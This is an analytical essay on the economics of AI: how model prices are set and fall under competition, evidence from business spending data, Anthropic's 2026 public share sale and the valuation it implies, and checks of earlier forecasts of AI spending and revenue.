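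Each extra hour of checking per week lowers the maximum price by $3,500, and at 25 hours a week the AI is worth nothing to the employer. Even expert users still have to step in often. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over six months, the company's researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks its agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours.

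An employer with only one analyst also can't cut the position when AI does 80% of the work, because someone still has to do the rest. An employer with five analysts could keep one to do the remaining fifth of everyone's work, as long as that work doesn't depend on having done the other 80%.

Willingness to pay can rise much faster than ability. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects and counts how many they complete well enough for a client to accept. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives that model, released in November 2026, a score of 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1, released in September. Suppose a freelancer would charge $500 for a project, checking the AI's attempt costs $70, and a failed attempt is worthless. The most a client would pay for an attempt by the older model is then

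0.179 × $500 − $70 = $19.50

The maximum price for the newer model is $136.50. The success rate little more than doubled, but the maximum price rose sevenfold. Below a success rate of 14%, the client wouldn't use the AI even if it were free. If AI became worth using for many kinds of work at about the same time, demand could jump. The argument about demonstrations depends on such a jump.

### Why the price can settle far below the maximum

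Employers compare an AI with other AIs as well as with a worker. If a rival system is available, the most an employer would pay is

rival's price + (*M* for this system − *M* for the rival)

Suppose the rival can do 70% of the analyst's work, and the costs of checking, errors and liability shrink in proportion. The rival is then worth $60,000 a year to the employer. If the rival costs $5,000, the seller of the better system can charge at most $15,000, even though that system is worth $70,000. If the two systems were equally good, neither seller could charge more than the other.

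Prices for the strongest models are already very close. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word), down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists the same $8 and $40 for OpenAI's best model, which also came out in November. Buyers can't count on one company being best at everything. Anthropic's own comparison puts Fable 5.2 ahead on most tests, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats it on business workflows, 53.9% to 51.4%.

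Open (*open-weight*) models limit prices further because many hosting companies can sell access to the same model. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that open models were cheapest at low and middle levels of ability, while closed models still had the best scores.

Gundlach and colleagues also measured how fast prices fall. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, they calculated the cost of running each model through a whole test. Unlike a comparison of token prices, this accounts for newer models using more tokens to reach an answer. They estimated with a regression that the cost of achieving a given score fell five- to tenfold a year on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. The trend for software engineering looked similar but was based on only 21 prices. Better algorithms alone cut costs about threefold a year, and cheaper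 hardware and stronger competition explain most of the rest.

Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI had earlier found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of ability, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent average of 13. Even at the slower five- to tenfold rate, an ability that costs $5,000 a year today would cost $500 to $1,000 next year and $50 to $200 the year after. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think the work that today's AI can do will very probably become a commodity, with buyers able to switch suppliers easily.

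Customers who always want the best model have instead faced rising costs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Epoch AI argues that such costs needn't persist, since the price of any given level of ability soon falls. So a seller can earn a lot from its newest model, but only for a limited time.

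### When high prices survive

A developer can charge a high price while its model is clearly ahead. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are a few months to a year behind the best closed ones. They also found that the price of reaching the highest scores on the science questions fell fastest, by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest scores. The most valuable abilities may therefore be the first to lose their high prices.

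A shortage of computing capacity can keep prices high even when the seller has no lead over its rivals, because a rival with no spare chips has no reason to undercut it. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, links OpenAI's more expensive subscriptions to this shortage. But prices can still drop quickly. ITPro cites an index of AI prices that fell from above $2 per million tokens in June 2026 to 99 cents by 5 September.

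A developer can also restrict who may buy. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. The generally available Fable 5.2 passes many questions on those subjects to weaker models, so an approved security company has few good substitutes for Mythos and might pay a great deal for it. But the restriction also reduces the number of customers.

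Finally, some buyers need to stay ahead of an opponent. If a company's attackers use the best available AI to look for flaws in its software, last year's model may be no use to it, even at a tenth of the price. Genewein and colleagues forecast that AI work will become a commodity, but they make an exception for such contests. They expect attackers and defenders to use much more AI as it gets cheaper, so total spending might not fall.

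OpenAI already charges very different prices for the same model depending on how long the customer can wait. These are the prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, calculated from TrustList's figures:

| Service | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| Batch | $20 |
| Background, within eight hours | $24 |
| Background, within two hours | $28 |
| Standard | $40 |
| Fast | $80 |
| Ultrafast, until the end of February 2027 | $120 |
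| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | $240 |

From March, customers who want the fastest service will pay 12 times as much as those willing to wait the longest. Faster service probably costs more to provide, so not all of the difference is profit. But the company planned to double its highest price while older abilities were getting cheaper, so it must expect some customers to value speed very highly.

### The $20,000 agent

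In March 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI planned to charge $2,000 a month for an AI agent to assist "high-income knowledge workers", $10,000 for one that works as a software developer and $20,000 for one that works as a PhD-level researcher. *Agents* are systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly prepares to launch AI agents* says the report drew on information that OpenAI had shared with investors. Slashdot's *OpenAI Plots Charging $20,000 a Month For PhD-Level Agents* adds that OpenAI had told some investors that agents might eventually bring in 20% to 25% of its revenue. All these figures come from one news report about a plan, so they are good evidence of what OpenAI hoped to charge but don't show that anyone agreed to pay it.

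In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a $500-a-month subscription and reduced what its $200 subscription included, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI adds $500(!) Pro subscription, nerfs its existing $200 tier*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, reports that the company launched new agents called dots at the same event. The $500 plan costs a quarter as much as the cheapest agent in the 2025 report and a fortieth as much as the most expensive.

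The earlier prices weren't absurd. If checking, errors and liability again change in proportion to output, the analyst's employer could justify each price if the AI did this much work:

| Monthly price | Yearly price | Analysts' work the AI must do |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $6,000 | 0.16 |
| $2,000 | $24,000 | 0.34 |
| $10,000 | $120,000 | 1.3 |
| $20,000 | $240,000 | 2.5 |

An AI that runs day and night could do the work of two and a half analysts, if the employer had that much for it to do. Developers and researchers often cost more than this analyst, so the AI would have to replace fewer of them. Competition seems a more likely obstacle to charging $240,000 than the value of the work, because the employer has no reason to pay that much if another company's AI does the same job for the price of its tokens.

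For a rough idea of that price, suppose an agent reads 2 million new tokens in a working day, rereads 50 million stored tokens and writes 1 million. With Fable 5.2, where rereading stored tokens costs 20 cents per million, the day would cost $66, excluding any storage charge, or $16,500 for 250 working days. GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $19,000 because its price for rereading stored tokens is twice as high. Either is less than a tenth of what the $20,000-a-month agent would have cost in a year.

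But some people use far more than this. By August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at customer prices, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. Over a 21-day month, that is about $12,600 and $147,000. Across the research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, whereas before June they had worked less than people did. So it can be worth running agents on a scale that would cost a customer far more than $20,000 a month. But OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices and has unusually strong reasons to want faster AI research, so an ordinary employer might use much less.

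Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how*, reports that OpenAI is giving 100,000 researchers free access to its leading models through 2027. OpenAI once hoped that customers like these would pay the most. At the planned price of $20,000 a month each for research agents, they would have paid $24 billion a year. The offer suggests that OpenAI saw little prospect of selling to most scientists at anything like that price. It doesn't show what the agents are worth, because few of these researchers could have afforded them and free access may win customers for later.

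### What companies' payments show

The best evidence on whether AI spending replaces labour comes from Ramp, an American company that handles other businesses' card payments and bills. Stevens (2026) used Ramp's records from 2021 to 2025 to compare spending on online freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, with spending on AI developers in *Payrolls to Prompts* (summarised in Ramp's *AI's first substitution*). The freelance marketplaces' share of all spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the AI developers' share rose from zero to nearly 3%.

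The companies that had relied most on freelancers switched to AI fastest. Stevens found that at these companies, each dollar drop in freelance spending came with only about 3 cents more spending on AI. If that reflects the price of replacing the work, AI sellers collected far less than the 50% of the wage used in the earlier calculation.

The true figure could be higher or lower. Stevens counted only payments to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which leaves out spending on other companies' AI software. Some firms may have stopped buying the work altogether or given it to their own staff. Freelance spending may also have been unusually high in 2021 because of the pandemic, in which case it would have fallen somewhat even without AI.

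Replacing freelancers can explain very little of the AI spending. Freelancers' share of spending fell by 0.52 percentage points. At 3 cents of AI spending for each dollar no longer spent on freelancers, that would account for less than 0.02 of the nearly 3 points spent on AI. The rest must have come from other budgets or from growth in total spending. It could include money that would have gone to software or new staff, but the payment shares can't separate the two.

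Companies have so far not bought AI mainly to cut staff. Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption* combines spending and employee data for more than 21,000 American firms. Firms that invested heavily in AI increased their headcount by 10% over the next two years, and their entry-level staff by 12%. AI may not have caused the increase, because growing companies have more money for new tools and more reason to hire. The result also doesn't rule out job losses elsewhere, since a firm could use AI to take business from competitors that then cut staff.

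If AI mostly helps employees do more, the value of the extra work limits its price, rather than the wage it could replace. An AI that made the $140,000 analyst 20% more productive could be worth up to $28,000 a year, or about $2,300 a month, before the costs of checking and integration. That would cover the cheapest agent in the 2025 plan without replacing anybody, provided the employer has a use for the extra work.

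Buyers have begun to resist paying for AI that fails. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that some large customers can choose to pay only when the AI completes a task, such as resolving a customer's complaint. In the freelance example, a client who would pay $136.50 for any attempt by Fable 5.2 would pay about $330 for an accepted one, since only 41.3% are accepted. The expected payment is the same, but the seller bears the risk of failure. Sellers can afford such terms only if they are fairly confident in their systems.

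Buyers worry about their total bills even though prices are falling. ITPro cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that token costs could exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. Companies can respond by switching models, which is fairly easy when several cloud providers sell the same ones. But TrustList notes that even customers moving to GPT-6.2 from an older OpenAI model may need to change their software. Ramp's spending shares don't measure buyers' loyalty because they don't include how many customers renew or switch.

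### How quickly buyers would respond to a demonstration

A public demonstration would probably matter less to buyers than to investors. An investor has to judge what a system might earn over many years, but an employer can test it on real work, such as last month's accounts. The trial is even cheaper if the employer pays only for completed work. A demonstration would mainly persuade employers to run a trial if they hadn't yet thought it worth the trouble.

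The contracts buyers have with their current workers and suppliers would determine which buyers switched to AI first. Ramp points out that companies can replace freelancers without severance pay or a formal dismissal process, and that freelance work usually consists of separate, well-defined tasks. Even so, the freelance marketplaces' share of spending took almost four years to fall by 79%, or about a third a year. AI was much weaker for most of that time. Permanent employees and long outsourcing contracts would take longer to replace than freelancers.

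Companies also need time to reorganise. To replace four out of five analysts, a company has to decide who checks the AI, who answers for its mistakes and what the remaining analyst does. If the parts of a job depend on one another, as in Mishkin's example of the email and the call, the employer may save nothing until it changes the whole job.

Regulation can stop a company from using AI it wants to buy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish work that AI could do from work that employers have automated, because rules or slow adoption can keep people in the job. A law may require a licensed person to sign an audit or a prescription. Data rules also add costs and delays. Anthropic charges 10% more to keep processing in the United States. By default, it also stores data from its Fable models for 30 days to monitor safety, which some customers may be unable to accept.

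Falling prices give employers little reason to wait, because a company that pays by the token can start now and pay less next year. At the $16,500 a year estimated above, the AI would save the analyst's employer $63,500 a year before the cost of integration. Waiting a year to adopt it would therefore lose the employer money even if the $30,000 cost of integration fell to zero. When the AI is barely worth using, however, even a small fall in the integration cost could justify waiting.

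People adopt AI quickly when it is cheap and easy to use. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use it every week, and it has spread faster than the personal computer did. More than half the population uses it in some countries, but probably less than 10% does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. About 33 years after the web reached the public, many of the world's workplaces still have little software for an AI to connect to.

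Employers could move large amounts of work to AI without dismissing anyone. Suppose 15% of office workers leave their jobs each year and employers give their work to AI instead of replacing them. After three years, AI would be doing 39% of the original work. If half of the world's $50 trillion wage bill pays for office work, the work moved to AI in the first year would have cost $3.75 trillion a year in wages. Sellers who charged half the wage would earn almost $1.9 trillion a year from that work. If they charged 3% of the wage, they would earn about $110 billion.

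## Anthropic's record share sale

Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay based on how much they use its AI. On 26 October 2026 it filed an S-1, the document in which a company sets out its accounts before selling shares to the American public. Its shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic (2026) reports that the public sale and a private one alongside it together raised $119.5 billion.

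Anyone could read Anthropic's accounts before buying shares, whereas outsiders know OpenAI's finances mostly from leaks. The sale therefore tests how much money investors will supply when they can check an AI developer's revenue themselves, but not how much more they would supply after a demonstration of general AI.

### Revenue, computing costs and cash

Revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, adds the third quarter from an amended version of the filing:

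| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $68 billion a year, about 0.14% of the world's wage bill.

Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at $7.3 billion in 2025, or 160% of revenue. In the first half of 2026 they were $8.9 billion, or 55% of revenue. Operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over those six months, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment, because it rents nearly all its computing power.

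The third-quarter loss came mainly from two items. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without those charges it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Most of the growth came from existing customers. Anthropic reports "net revenue retention" of about 900%, meaning established customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before, while total revenue had risen about twelvefold in a year. About 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million in the previous twelve months. But many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future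 revenue under contract, less than two months of sales at the third-quarter rate.

Anthropic also depends on suppliers that own part of it. According to Huxiu, Amazon has invested about $11 billion and may provide up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic has promised to buy at least $110 billion of computing from Amazon. Google has invested about $10 billion this year and may add up to $30 billion. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that these ties could affect how much computing power it can get and what it pays for it.

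### Why the net loss was $80.7 billion

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months in which its operations generated cash. Nearly all of the loss came from *convertible notes*, loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can exchange the loan for 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises from $100 billion to $500 billion, the loan is worth $5 billion. The company then records a larger debt and a $4 billion loss, although no money has left its bank account. When the investor takes the shares, the debt disappears. The existing owners bear the real cost, because they now hold a smaller part of a more valuable company.

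Anthropic lost $72.4 billion in this way as its valuation rose. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, attributes another $8.8 billion in losses to agreements to sell such notes. The operating loss was only $0.7 billion, and other income, presumably interest, offset a little over $1 billion of the total losses.

### From $276 billion to $901 billion of commitments

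Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments differ more than threefold, mainly because they cover different things. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) covers three suppliers, and *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) covers one type of contract. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a rough total for the October filing, and *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the total from a 10 November amendment.

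| Total | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity | Sean |
| $321.4 billion | Leases signed by 30 June that had not yet started | Global Data Center Hub |
| $441 billion | The 70% of $630 billion in seven large contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel | Tully |
| $475 billion | Minimum purchases of cloud computing | Kahn |
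| Up to $750 billion | Those purchases plus leases on chips | Kahn |
| About $800 billion | All compute commitments in the October filing | Mowshowitz |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in the November amendment, mostly for computing | EconoTimes |

These totals overlap, so adding them would count the same contracts several times. The last total is the most complete. Anthropic expects $70.7 billion of it to fall due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, another $381 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the remaining $449 billion between 2031 and 2045. If the later payments are spread evenly, the whole sum has a present value of about $570 billion at a discount rate of 8%.

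Anthropic has to order this capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in. Dario Amodei says the company therefore plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

### The sale and the first weeks of trading

The day before pricing, Anthropic was still offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and raised the number of shares to 980 million, for a total of $81.3 billion, the figure in most early reports. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. Existing shareholders sold a small part of the shares, so Anthropic received $91.6 billion before fees.

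Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought a further $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. These companies sell to Anthropic, and they provided about 22% of the total. Suppliers provided a much larger share of OpenAI's $122 billion, so Anthropic's sale is better evidence of what other investors will pay.

Anthropic's initial public offering was the largest ever, ahead of SpaceX's in June, and the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors (Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). The first trade was at $111.50, which briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares closed at $97.17, 13% below the first trade but 17% above the offering price of $83. If Anthropic had sold all its new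 shares at the closing price, it would have raised about $20 billion more.

Moadel's *Anthropic Has Jumped 20% Since Its First Close in November* (2026) describes sharp swings in the share price over the next few days as existing shareholders became free to sell. The price fell below its first closing price and recovered in the second week. On 3 December it reached a record $123.18 and closed at $119.68, 44% above the sale price (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026)).

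### Why one share price gives several valuations

A company's *basic* value is its share price multiplied by the number of shares that exist. Its *fully diluted* value also counts shares it may have to issue later, such as those promised to employees. The difference matters to buyers because extra shares make each share worth less. If a company worth $1,000 has 100 shares, each is worth $10, but if it also owes its staff 25 more, each is worth $8.

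Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) found 13.09 billion shares in the amended filing, plus 2.85 billion that employees could receive through options and stock units. The table adds the 302 million shares Anthropic sold when it enlarged the offering.

| Shares included | Number | Value at $83 | Value at $119.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably voting (Class A) shares only | 7.7 billion | $0.6 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
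| All existing shares | 13.4 billion | $1.1 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| Plus options and stock units | 16.2 billion | $1.3 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
| The count behind the widely reported value | 18.1 billion | $1.5 trillion | $2.2 trillion |

The first row shows why Moadel values the company at only about $905 billion at $117 a share. The last row is calculated backwards from the $1.5 trillion valuation in headlines on Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News*, and it also fits the $2 trillion valuation at the opening price. The additional 1.8 billion shares may include some that Amazon, Google and Broadcom could acquire by providing more money. Counting every option as a full share slightly overstates dilution, because employees must pay to exercise their options.

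### How far the money goes

Anthropic received $117.6 billion from the two sales, which is 13% of its $900.9 billion of commitments. That would cover the first year's $70.7 billion and leave $47 billion. The commitments average $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, so the full proceeds would cover one year of that period.

The company had another $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level until the end of 2030, revenue and cash would total about $538 billion, against $452 billion of commitments. The remaining $86 billion, or $20 billion a year, would have to cover everything else, which cost about $16 billion a year in the first half of 2026. Anthropic could therefore just about cover its costs through 2030 without growing, but it would have almost nothing left for the $449 billion due afterwards.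 If its revenue halved, it would run out of money in about three years.

### The growth and margin that the price requires

Shareholders need far more growth than the suppliers do. Assume, as in the earlier calculation for OpenAI, that investors want 10% a year and that free cash flow grows by 3% a year after 2030. Assume also that Anthropic spends its present cash by then. A fully diluted value of $1.5 trillion today has to become about $2.2 trillion in 2030, which requires free cash flow that year of

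$2.2 trillion × (0.10 − 0.03) ≈ $154 billion

The revenue this requires depends on how much of each dollar the company keeps. The table shows growth over four years, starting from revenue of $68 billion a year.

| Free cash flow as a share of revenue | 2030 revenue needed at $83 | Yearly growth | 2030 revenue needed at $119.68 | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $770 billion | 84% | $1,110 billion | 101% |
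| 30% | $510 billion | 66% | $740 billion | 82% |
| 40% | $385 billion | 54% | $555 billion | 69% |

Anthropic kept about 21% in the first half of 2026. In June PitchBook (2026) estimated that an earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with 40% to 50% of it left after the direct cost of serving customers. In proportion, a valuation of $1.5 trillion would require $540 billion to $700 billion. PitchBook also calculated that the company would be worth 70% to 81% less if the share left after direct costs fell below 35%. A price war could therefore hurt shareholders badly even if customers used much more AI.

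The middle row, $510 billion, is nearly twice what OpenAI expects to earn in 2030. To earn that much by charging half the wage, Anthropic would have to do work that now costs about $1 trillion a year, or 2% of the wage bill. At 3 cents per dollar of labour, the rate Stevens found among companies that had relied heavily on freelancers, it would have to do $17 trillion of work, a third of the wage bill. Justifying the price would therefore take something close to general AI if AI labour is cheap, but only a very successful product if it stays expensive.

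### General AI or a fast-growing software business

Buyers who wanted to bet on general AI could find plenty of support in the filing. Huxiu says Anthropic describes two loops in it: use of Claude helps to improve the model, and revenue pays for more research. Anthropic also expects AI that meets a higher standard than general AI to be widely available within a few years. This AI would equal or surpass the best human experts in most professional and scientific fields.

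Mowshowitz reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that builds its own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says today's agents can run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, but dates the closing of the loop only as "20XX?". In the November amendment, however, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

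Investors seem to have paid more attention to sales. Before the third-quarter figures came out, they discussed a valuation of around $2 trillion. Afterwards, Parekh reports, some discussed $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion. A week after Anthropic added the statement about accelerated progress, it proposed a price range that valued the company at roughly $1.25 trillion to $1.4 trillion on the widest share count. Shares in other AI companies also fell in early November, so slower growth may not fully explain the lower valuation.

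The contrast with OpenAI also supports the software explanation. In the same month that investors bought $93.5 billion of Anthropic's shares, OpenAI could not find enough buyers for a $20 billion share sale. Anyone who simply expected general AI soon should have wanted shares in both companies. Anthropic had a better recent operating record, and its shares were easier to resell. Still, some buyers may have thought Anthropic would build general AI first.

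Trading since the listing provides little evidence on this question. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the second day, but the shares fell below their first close. New selling by existing shareholders could have hidden a positive reaction. The shares reached their record high three days after Anthropic published cryptography results found by Claude, but large technology companies also called for faster adoption of new encryption standards that week.

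The price could also reflect both. Suppose Anthropic would be worth $1 trillion as an ordinary software company and $6 trillion if it built a general AI and kept its lead. The sale price of $1.5 trillion then implies a 10% chance of general AI, and the price on 3 December implies 23%. If the ordinary business were worth $1.5 trillion by itself, the sale price would imply no chance of general AI. Nobody can observe what the ordinary business is worth, so the price alone isn't enough to work out what investors expect.

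On the same assumptions, a convincing demonstration would let Anthropic raise about $470 billion by selling the same 8% of the company, four times what it received in November. Buyers would still have to trust Anthropic to pass on the gains. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust elects most of the board (Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)). As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. It warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also tells them that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to close the loop, which implies that those rivals might close it too.

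## Earlier forecasts of spending and revenue, checked against 2026

Anthropic's shareholders are relying on revenue in 2030, which nobody can check yet, but some older forecasts can already be checked. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated future spending on AI training. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had become an AI investor, projected how AI investment would grow. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, has calculated since 2023 how much revenue AI chips must bring in. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most recent forecast, in February 2026.

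| Forecast | Nearest 2026 figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra: the largest training run costs about $1.4 billion in 2026 | Hundreds of millions of dollars | High, for known models |
| Cotra: one run never costs more than 1% of GDP | Less than a hundredth of 1% | Untestable until about 2042 |
| Aschenbrenner: $500 billion of AI investment in 2026 | About $765 billion | Low |
| Aschenbrenner: a large technology company sells AI at a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | $68 billion a year at Anthropic | High, perhaps by only a few months |
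| Cahn: one year's chips need $200 billion (2023) or $600 billion (2024) of revenue | Nobody can trace revenue to those chips | Untestable |
| Cahn: only general AI could justify the planned spending | None | Untestable |
| Amodei: several trillion dollars a year by 2028 or 2029 | About $765 billion | Not yet due, but above most analysts' forecasts |

### The cost of the largest training run

Cotra's report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, estimated when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI. Cotra assumed the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, in 2020 dollars, and then double in cost every two years. That gives $1.4 billion for 2026, or nearly $1.7 billion in 2023 dollars.

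Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to estimate that the most expensive known training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of 2023 dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. If GPT-4 cost $50 million, that run cost about $500 million, and Cotra's figure was more than three times too high.

The comparison covers only models that outsiders know about. Cotra argued that unreleased models might cost two to eight times as much as released ones. If that is still true, the largest run of 2026 could have cost $1 billion to $4 billion, and the forecast could be right.

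Other forecasters predicted too little spending. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The typical participant expected the largest training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million, but companies have already spent several times that on a single run.

Cotra capped spending on a single training run at 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, which today would be about $310 billion. On her path, spending would not reach that ceiling until about 2042. American investment in AI data centres and hardware already exceeds 1% of GDP, but this is consistent with her ceiling because most of the money does not go into any one run. Denain and Wu explain that before the final run, a company carries out many experiments and develops some models it never releases. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of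 AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 20 times the cost of the largest known run.

A reasonable spending forecast can also be part of a poor forecast of general AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of the report's contested assumptions held up, but its central estimate that general AI would arrive in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

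### Aschenbrenner's path to $8 trillion

In the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected world AI investment to grow from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. Goldman Sachs puts AI capital expenditure in 2026 at $765 billion, so his forecast for that year was about a third too low.

Stock Alarm's *Situational Awareness, Two Years Later* (2026) identifies the $8 trillion as one of the essay's main predictions. To reach that figure, investment would have to grow by 80% a year from its 2026 level. Goldman Sachs's baseline reaches only $1.6 trillion in 2031, which implies growth of 16% a year. Goldman starts from what Wall Street expects Nvidia to sell and works out the buildings and power the chips would need, so the baseline isn't a forecast of demand.

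Aschenbrenner was less accurate about revenue. OpenAI's sales had been doubling every six months, and he extended that trend to suggest that a company such as Google or Microsoft could reach an annual rate of $100 billion in AI revenue by mid-2026. Large technology companies mix AI with other products in their accounts, so the best available comparison is Anthropic, whose revenue reached an annual rate of $68 billion in the third quarter. If that rate grew by 47% again in the fourth quarter, it would reach $100 billion about six months later than he suggested.

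The essay also expected that once a company passed $100 billion in revenue, the largest technology companies would go "all out", each investing "many hundreds of billions" and selling bonds on the same scale (Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024)). Some of this spending came before the revenue that Aschenbrenner thought would unlock it. Amazon spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment in a single quarter of 2026, a rate of about $310 billion a year. Bond sales have not reached the scale he expected. Amazon's totalled about $63 billion in the first eleven months of 2026.

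### How much revenue the chips need

In *AI's $200B Question* (September 2023), Cahn started with $50 billion a year of Nvidia chip sales. He doubled it to cover the other costs of a data centre, then doubled it again so that the companies selling AI to customers could keep half of their revenue. This gave $200 billion, the revenue needed over the whole life of one year's chips. He generously assumed that AI would bring in about $75 billion, which left a gap of $125 billion.

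The same calculation gave $600 billion in June 2024 (Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question*), $840 billion a year later, and $1.5 trillion by July 2026 (Cahn, 2026, *AI's $1.5T Question*). Cahn puts the total for all AI chips bought since ChatGPT's launch at about $3 trillion. As a check, Cahn doubles the $750 billion of data-centre spending expected in 2026, which also gives $1.5 trillion. But the two methods aren't independent, since Nvidia's sales are a large part of that spending.

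In 2023 the second dollar covered the energy to run the chips. The 2024 version added buildings and backup generators, and by 2026 it covered everything else companies spend on building a data centre. Cahn also warns that estimates that start from Nvidia's sales will increasingly understate the requirement, because memory has become more expensive and companies are buying more chips from other suppliers.

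In general,

revenue needed over the equipment's life = data-centre spending / (1 − *m*)

where *m* is the share of revenue that remains after paying for the data centres. The equipment's life doesn't change this total, but it does change how much must come in each year. For $750 billion of spending:

| Useful life | Margin of one third | Margin of one half | Margin of two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
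| 3 years | $375 billion a year | $500 billion a year | $750 billion a year |
| 5 years | $225 billion a year | $300 billion a year | $450 billion a year |
| 6 years | $188 billion a year | $250 billion a year | $375 billion a year |
| **Total over its life** | **$1.1 trillion** | **$1.5 trillion** | **$2.3 trillion** |

A higher margin raises the revenue required because less of each dollar of revenue goes towards the data centre. Cahn uses a margin of one half. The one-third column matches a simplified example that Amodei gave Patel, in which $100 billion of computing, half of it used for training, supports $150 billion of revenue.

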